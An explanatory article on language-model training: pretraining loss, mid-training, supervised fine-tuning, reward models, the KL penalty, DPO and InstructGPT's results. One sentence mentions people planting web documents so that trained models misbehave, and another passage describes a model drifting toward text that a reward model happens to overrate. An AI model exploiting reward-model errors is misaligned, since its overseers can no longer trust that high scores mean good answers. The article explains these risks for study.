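# Pretraining and fine-tuning with feedback from programmers and beta testers

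## What are the two stages, and whose feedback is used?

Developers train most AI language models, the programs behind coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further to respond to requests as intended, using a much smaller body of material that people have selected, written or judged. Those people include programmers, whom the developer pays for their coding skill, and beta testers, who get access to the model before or early in its release.

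A language model is a neural network, which consists of a large set of numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Models process text as tokens, which *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. To write a paragraph, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

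During training, the developer's software gives the model an example, compares the model's prediction with the continuation in the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In pretraining, any stretch of text can serve as an example because it already contains the right answer, the next token. Fine-tuning mostly needs examples that somebody has to make, such as a request with a good answer, or a request with two answers and a judgment of which is better.

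### One request, two answers

Suppose someone types "fix this function" and pastes in a few lines of Python that should average a list of numbers but crash when the list is empty. A base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, has learned only what tends to follow such text. On the web, that may be a corrected function, a second broken function, a line saying that the homework is due tomorrow, or a stranger asking what the error message was. The base model could produce any of these, since each is a reasonable prediction. A fine-tuned model will usually return a corrected function with a remark about the empty list, because fine-tuning has made that kind of reply far more likely for such requests.

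That example is invented, but developers have published real ones. OpenAI (2023) reports that when someone asks the GPT-4 base model to "write a story about a princess", it usually extends the sentence, for example by adding "who loves horses", instead of writing a story. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of base GPT-3, which may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the question were on an exam paper.

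The closest published case to the broken function comes from InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave both models a short function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what a list in it called C was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. InstructGPT explained that the list holds intermediate values as the function runs, an answer Ouyang and colleagues call not quite correct. They chose the prompt to make the contrast visible, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time. So the models differed here largely in how reliably they answered.

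A reply can also have the right form and still be wrong. The post that launched ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022) includes a sample conversation in which a user pastes some Go code and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT first asks for more context, as a helpful colleague might. It then suggests that the code may never close a channel (Go's device for passing values between tasks that run at the same time) and offers a line to close it. But the second statement in the user's code already closes that channel when the function ends. The same post lists "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers among ChatGPT's known limitations.

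### OpenAI's "two step process"

OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) eleven weeks after launching ChatGPT, when users were complaining of politically biased and offensive answers. It describes a "two step process" for shaping the chatbot. In the first step, the model predicts what comes next in a big dataset that contains parts of the internet. For example, it might learn to complete "instead of turning left, she turned ___". From billions of sentences, it learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in those sentences.

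The second step narrows the model's behaviour with a smaller dataset, which OpenAI produces together with human reviewers. The reviewers rate possible outputs for a range of example inputs, following guidelines that the company writes. Since nobody can foresee every input, the guidelines cover only a few categories, and the model must generalise from the ratings to requests the reviewers never saw. Some of the guidance is specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some is broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). OpenAI held weekly meetings with the reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance. It instructed reviewers in the guidelines not to favour any political group, and called biases that emerge anyway "bugs, not features".

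OpenAI wrote this short account while under criticism, and it does not give the number of reviewers. The account does make clear that OpenAI decided what reviewers should look for and the reviewers made the individual judgements.

### Whose feedback

OpenAI's documents also use "labeler" and "AI trainer" for reviewers, and CSET uses "annotator"; "rater" covers them all. Four groups of people, not only raters, contribute to fine-tuning, and they supply different things.

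The developer's staff write the guidelines, choose the data and decide difficult cases. Hired programmers do work that requires coding skill, such as writing worked solutions, correcting a model's code and writing tests that a program must pass. Other paid raters write example answers to more general requests and judge which of several model answers is better. Beta testers and ordinary users provide requests, complaints about bad answers, and a record of how they used the good ones.

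A single training example for InstructGPT could combine contributions from a customer, a contractor and OpenAI's researchers. The customer typed a request into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where a recurring notice warned that the company might train on what customers entered. One of about 40 contractors then wrote a good answer to the request or ranked several answers from the model. The contractor followed instructions from the researchers, who also settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The customer thus influenced the example's topic, the contractor influenced the answer, and the researchers influenced the standard for a good one. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the contractors could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer. They also say the customers were an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from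 a waitlist that had begun with its own employees.

Programmers barely figure in that account. Code made up a tiny minority of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, and the researchers generally told contractors to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise. An AI developer that wants people to judge code well needs raters who can read it, which is why it might hire programmers as a separate group.

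Feedback from early users may change a system's filters or usage rules without changing the model's weights. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect comments, and ran a contest with up to $500 in credits for useful reports. It also gives outside experts early access to new models so that they can probe for risks. The company says it uses what it learns from users to adjust the model's outputs, its moderation systems (separate filters that catch unwanted content) and its usage policies.

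### Where the method comes from

Both halves of the method are older than chatbots. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Howard and Ruder pretrained a language model, ULMFiT, on 28,595 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it to classify texts, such as film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also learned from 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. In June 2018, OpenAI used the same sequence for GPT-1, which was built on the transformer, the network design its successors still use. Learning from human comparisons began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots,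 and trained a second network to predict which clip the contractors would prefer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. From 2019, researchers applied the same idea to pretrained language models, at first to make them continue a text in a given style or summarise one. With InstructGPT, it was extended to instructions of all kinds in 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November that year.

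### Why "two stages" is a simplification

Describing the process as two stages is a simplification. Howard and Ruder used three steps, pretraining their model, then training it to predict the text of film reviews, and finally training it to classify them. For ChatGPT, raters first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI repeated the ranking and retraining several times. Developers now use "post-training" to mean all the fine-tuning steps between the base model and the released one.

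Most companies do not publish the details of how they train their models, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and training logs for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the paper lists six steps before the first release of the reasoning model.

| Step | What the model trains on | Time taken |
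|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | about 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | 100 billion selected tokens per run, with much maths, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers with the reasoning written out | about 2 days |
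| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | problems on which the model earns a reward for good answers | about 5 days |

Even this chain isn't fixed. After the release, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. That extra run took about 4,700 processor-days, more than a tenth of the roughly 40,700 used for the pretraining in the top row. InstructGPT's final fine-tuning runs took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, according to figures from Ouyang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two ratios come from different laboratories and don't measure quite the same thing, but it suggests that post-training can now be a substantial part of the work.

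Mid-training has the least settled name of the steps in the table. It continues text prediction after the bulk of pretraining, using a smaller and more carefully selected collection of text. A footnote in *OctoThinker* (2025) cites a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that the term has no standard definition and define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data, such as code, maths or instructions, with general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. If the developer leaves out the general text, researchers call it continued pretraining.

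*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as widespread in leading systems, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts its share at 5–10% of the computation for the base model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats pretraining, mid-training and post-training as choices that a developer should make together and judge by the finished model's performance rather than the base model's score.

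Liu and colleagues tested what mid-training adds by pretraining models of up to a billion parameters on web text, changing part of the mixture partway through the run, and then fine-tuning each model on a particular task. They added code about a tenth of the way through, far earlier than the mid-training of Olmo 3. When code made up 20% of the mixture from then on, the largest model's prediction error on Python after fine-tuning fell from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixtures with maths, instructions or general knowledge left that error practically unchanged. Maths data helped with maths problems in the same way, though less. The models are very small by current standards, and a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee working code. Still, the results give developers a reason to add code before they receive any feedback from programmers.

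Mid-training also makes base models harder to distinguish from fine-tuned ones. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data for Olmo 3 to prepare the model for post-training. A base model like this has already been trained on many requests paired with answers, so it would probably handle "fix this function" better than GPT-3 did. For the same reason, its behaviour is a poor guide to what a model learns from ordinary web text alone.

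## What does pretraining teach a model?

Pretraining directly teaches a model only to give a high probability to the next token in its training text. A base model learns to conjugate verbs and close brackets in Python because these abilities improve its predictions. The rule for scoring those predictions therefore explains a good deal about what a base model knows and why it makes a poor assistant.

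### The prediction loss

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The training software looks up the probability of the token that really comes next, takes its natural logarithm and reverses the sign. Averaging the results over all positions gives the loss:

loss = average of −ln *p*(correct token)

In OpenAI's example, "instead of turning left, she turned ___", the text might continue with "right". A model that gave "right" a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 at that position, while one that gave it 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30, about ten times as much. Raising the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the loss by only 0.12, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces it by 2.30, so the largest reductions come from tokens that the model had considered very unlikely. The software then adjusts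 the weights to make "right" more probable in that context and the alternatives less probable, without giving the model any reason why "right" was correct.

Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy or, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the log-perplexity. They usually measure it on text held out of the training data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The differences multiply across tokens, so over 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 typically gives the true text a probability about ten billion times as high as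 a model at 0.99 does.

### What a model has to learn in order to predict

A program that only counted which words tend to follow "turned" would spread its guesses over "out", "around", "to" and many others. To give "right" a probability of 0.8, a model has to use "instead of" and "left" from earlier in the sentence. Grammar helps because it rules out most of the vocabulary at most positions. Facts help with sentences such as "The capital of France is". In a Python function that averages a list called "prices", the next token after "sum(" is probably "prices", a name that may have appeared only once, several lines earlier. If a programmer has just commented that the function crashes on an empty list, a check for empty lists is likely to follow.

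The argument that pretraining teaches reasoning is similar. Sums like 347 + 586 each appear too rarely on the web for a model to memorise them all, so a model with some method of adding will predict the answers better than a model without one. But lowering the loss doesn't guarantee a sound method, because a shortcut that works on the training text lowers the loss just as well.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how prediction relates to skill in chess, where they could control all the training data. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. They wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a flag for special cases such as check. They then tested the models on 1,480 puzzles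 in which only one move is best at each step. At every model size, further pretraining raised the puzzle scores. For a fixed amount of computation, the balance of model size and data that best predicted human games was close to the balance that solved the most puzzles.

The team then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 for anything else. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted well how often a model solved a puzzle at the first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Versions with longer pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. Researchers still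 dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. Both studies used small models and problems that a program can mark, so the link may be weaker for writing or advice.

### Likely text and good answers

People who play fast chess online make many mistakes, and a model that predicts their games well will predict the mistakes too. The same holds for ordinary text, because the pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts what the author wrote next, whether or not it was true, helpful or safe.

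Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after a certain kind of question the training text continues with an answer 50% of the time, another question 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, 1.03, by matching those percentages exactly. A model that gave the answer a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly would average 1.55. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for answering more often than its training text does, even when an answer would be more helpful. This is why base GPT-3 could treat a question as one line of an exam paper, and why a base model may follow a question with more questions.

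The same arithmetic applies to a true statement and a popular misconception. When the misconception is more common in a given kind of text, a model lowers its loss by making it more probable there. The model may still have learned the truth. Its probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the same base model can complete a sentence correctly in the style of a textbook and wrongly in the style of a forum post. When OpenAI proposed the loss as a common measure for the industry, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

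Pachocki himself lists further weaknesses. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some tokens in any text are unpredictable, as in the invented example above, where no model could get below 1.03. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it far more capable but leaves the loss unchanged. He also concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

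Benchmark scores are also an unreliable guide to a base model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models by training computation and finds that larger base models often score below smaller ones. The best scores of post-trained models rise much more steadily with computation. A likely reason is that a base model's score depends on both what it has learned and how readily it produces the kind of answer the test requires.

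### Faults in the training data

A model learns to reproduce errors and biases as well as facts, because all of them help it predict its training text. How often a pattern appears matters more than how good it is. If programmers often publish code with a certain security hole, a model has to learn to reproduce the hole to predict their code well. Developers can filter out some of this material before training, but they cannot check trillions of tokens by hand.

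Even a very large model has gaps in its knowledge, and they are hard to notice when it gives a false answer instead of leaving the question unanswered. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% falsely, leaving only 0.4% unanswered. This was the best result of the four models compared. GPT-4.5 had also been fine-tuned, so the test can't show which stage caused the false answers. But pretraining gives a model few examples of admitting ignorance, since people who don't know the answer to a question seldom publish a page saying so.

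In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) deliberately left a gap in a model's pretraining data to study how later training might fill it. In their artificial task, a small transformer sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to work out the hidden weights that connect them. Each input consists of 400 numbers, and in the pretraining data half of those numbers had only a tenth of the variance of the others. In the final test, that half varied fully. According to their analysis, the best fine-tuning examples are those the pretrained model handles poorly because they come from the half that varied little in pretraining. A small set of these works well for supervised fine-tuning, and adding much more data can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Experiments with GPT-2, a much older language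 model design, supported the analysis. The task is very different from natural language, and the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler calculation, but the result gives developers a reason to find out what a base model lacks before they pay people to write examples.

Training data can also contain the answers to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Many benchmarks are on the public web with their solutions, and if a model trains on a copy, it can memorise the answers and get a score that overstates its ability. Shen and colleagues guarded against this by ensuring that no board position appeared in more than one of their pretraining, fine-tuning and test collections. OpenAI's use of its private code to measure the loss also offers some protection, provided that the code stays out of the training data.

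People can also plant documents on the web, hoping that models trained on them will misbehave.

### GPT-4.5 and the division of compute

In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Lee and his guests recount a December 2024 conference talk in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining as the field knew it was ending because developers had run out of internet text. Two months after the talk, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it presented as an example of what more pretraining could still achieve. OpenAI had also expanded the model's post-training, using both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. But GPT-4.5 answered without first writing out its reasoning, so OpenAI's comparison of it with o3-mini, a model it had trained to reason, is informative.

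| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor GPT-4o on every row, which fits the idea that pretraining improves a model broadly, but it was far behind o3-mini on competition maths and software repair. It was also expensive to run, and OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from its programming interface in July 2025. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI regarded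 the model as worse at coding than a smaller one from its rival Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". This is an outsider's guess, though OpenAI's next step fits it.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably took less compute (total calculation) than GPT-4.5's. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. According to Epoch AI, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024. Then new ways of training models to reason made post-training far more productive, so a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well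 as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model, as well as tasks and data that take time to design. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

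Shen and colleagues found a related pattern in chess. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. With little compute, improving the pretrained model first worked better, and large amounts of reinforcement learning were effective only on a well-pretrained model.

The amount of computation used for post-training varies widely with the kind of model. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers of a smaller model report figures that put post-training at about 0.6% of all the calculations. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the processor time used to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose training steps the Allen Institute published. The base model and a first round of fine-tuning, shared by both finished versions, took about 1.12 million processor-hours.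 Further post-training took about 7,100 hours for the version that answers directly and 96,600 for the version that reasons at length. Most of the energy used in the reasoning version's further post-training went into generating trial answers for the model to learn from.

All of these numbers cover only final training runs, which use the smaller share of development compute. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs used 82% of the processor time for the Olmo 3 family, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was cheaper.

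The work that developers outsource has also shifted. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026) that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures are the company's own and measure projects, not compute.

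Epoch AI expected the move away from pretraining to be temporary. By one estimate, reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon take up the whole budget, and developers would then have to expand everything together. OpenAI's loss figures are at least consistent with that forecast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss falls quickly. He also reports doubts about the chart. The older models may have split text into tokens differently, the held-out code sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki credits the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating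 the two. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, to show how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs and how much from better methods.

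## How does human feedback change a model?

A base model has learned to predict both good and bad answers, and human feedback makes the good ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) illustrates the aim with a coding assistant. The assistant should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write code like the more skilled programmers in its training data, who may be rare.

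OpenAI's training sequence for InstructGPT is still the easiest example of how human feedback changes a model. First, people write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare answers the model has produced, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

### Supervised fine-tuning

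Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but each training text is a request followed by a good answer. Developers usually leave the request out of the loss so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. An example for "fix this function" might contain the broken Python, a corrected version and a sentence about the empty list. After training on thousands of varied examples, the model also gives this kind of reply to requests that no example covered.

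The loss is only a rough measure of progress at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on its example answers 16 times. After the first pass, its predictions of held-out answers got worse, which normally means a model has begun to memorise. But raters still preferred the answers it gave after further passes.

One reason may be that the loss counts every token alike. A wrong variable name that breaks a program can add no more to the loss than an unexpected synonym in a comment. SFT also shows the model only answers to imitate, with none to avoid, and it teaches the habits of whoever wrote the examples. The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, took some of their examples from other models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that examples mentioning a cutoff date for training data were associated with a tendency to invent such dates and to start replies with "As an AI language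 model...". The developers removed those examples before training later versions.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Choosing between two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so developers can collect comparisons more cheaply than examples. The model can also learn something about bad answers from comparisons. For InstructGPT, a rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

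Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer that the model tries out, which is far more than raters could judge. The developer therefore trains a reward model to predict their judgements. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer replaced so that it gives a single number, the reward, instead of probabilities for the next token. Training relies on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

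P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A fixes the function and explains the problem, while answer B only fixes it. If A's reward is 1.2 and B's is 0.2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

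The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the software widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the software narrows the gap by more.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change nothing, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all raters. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model learns to score both about equally, and the scores don't show that the raters disagreed.

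InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion, the size of the largest model it scored, could be unstable. In a test that divided the raters into groups, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other raters. Two raters agreed with each other about as often.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

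During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the software makes the answer more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. This trial and error is necessary because the model writes by choosing separate tokens. A small change in the weights may leave a choice unchanged or switch it abruptly, so the software cannot trace the reward directly back to the weights as it does with a prediction error. OpenAI used the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the model.

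A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. A model that pursues reward without any restraint can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, or repeat one high-scoring kind of answer. To prevent this, developers subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL

KL = average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

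In these formulas, y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one after SFT. Both averages are over the answers that the model in training produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, either kept β constant or varied it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

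Mathematicians can solve this objective exactly. The best probabilities are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total, Z, to add up to 1. To see why, call these best probabilities π*(y). Rearranging their definition gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this reward into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β ln Z, which training cannot change, minus β times the divergence between π and π*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum exactly when π equals π*.

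To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a model has only three possible replies to "fix this function", with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to see the error message | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Fixes the function without comment | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Fixes the function and explains the fault | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

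With β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^2 = 7.39, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their total, 1.219, gives the fourth column. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, so the best reply becomes by far the most likely, although it started at 1%.

With β = 1, the worst reply is still the most common because moving further from the original probabilities would increase the penalty more than the reward. If the model always gave the best reply, it would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61, for a total of −2.61. Leaving the probabilities alone would give a total of 0.11, and the compromise in the table gives 0.20. Lowering β makes larger moves worthwhile, but it also makes mistakes in the reward model more harmful. If the reward model overrates a reply by 1 point, that reply's probability relative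 to the others rises by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and about 55 with β = 0.25.

Reinforcement learning can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, since zero times any number is zero. Language models practically never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has much the same effect. If a correct solution turns up once in a million attempts and training samples only a few thousand, the solution will probably never be sampled, so it doesn't matter how highly the reward model would have scored it. SFT doesn't have this problem because the example supplies the answer. This is a good reason to do SFT first, since it makes useful kinds of answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reward.

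### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is cumbersome because the developer has to train a separate reward model and then generate and score answers throughout the reinforcement learning. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but avoids both steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons.

It uses the formula for the best probabilities in reverse. For any model, one can work out the rewards for which its present probabilities would be the best possible:

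r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a given request, and the comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

The expression no longer contains the reward model, only probabilities computed by the language model and its frozen copy. In the table, with β = 1, the best reply became 6.06 times as probable as before and the second-best 2.23 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.80 and 0.80, and their difference of 1 equals the difference between the replies' rewards, 2 and 1.

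Training then works as it does for a reward model. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the formula gives 50% for every pair. For each pair, the software raises the probability of the answer that the rater preferred and lowers that of the other. It makes a larger change when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order than when it ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is still present implicitly, because the formula measures every change against the frozen copy.

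DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective in theory but can produce different models. DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones as the model changes, including mistakes that the original comparisons never covered. DPO's theory also works best when the answers in the collection came from the starting model. When they didn't, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising posts and replying to single messages, DPO did as well as PPO or better, but their largest model had only 6 billion parameters.

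DPO has nevertheless become common, at least among developers who publish their methods. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes two models that went through DPO after SFT, each with its own published set of answer pairs. DPO also leaves auditors with less to check because it doesn't use a separate reward model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that the reward model in RLHF is an independent model that needs its own validation.

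### InstructGPT's results

People seldom typed instructions into plain GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to invent tasks, write instructions with a few worked examples, and write requests based on what people on OpenAI's waitlist had said they wanted to do. They then put an early model trained on this material in the Playground, and customers' requests to it supplied most of the data. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal details, took at most 200 requests from any customer, and put no customer in both the training and test sets.

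This gave them about 13,000 requests for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The first two sets included requests from both contractors and customers, and contractors wrote or ranked the answers. The third came only from customers and needed no human judgements, because the reward model scored the answers. Nearly half of the customers' requests asked for a piece of text such as a story, and about an eighth were open questions.

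In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got such a prompt. They also preferred it to a model of the same size trained only with SFT about 73% of the time, so comparisons and reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

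These figures measure how well the answers suited raters, and a small model can follow an instruction neatly while knowing much less than a large one. The test requests could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers wrote them for one of its earlier versions, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used requests that customers had sent to GPT-3.

A second, less noticed comparison may be more useful for deciding what data to buy. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the one fine-tuned on about 13,000 requests with contractors' answers. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and factual questions. These two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while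 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

The evidence on truthfulness is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section describes the improvement as "small but significant" and reports that the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which raters preferred to the full-sized GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. The evidence is firmer for tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of these cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

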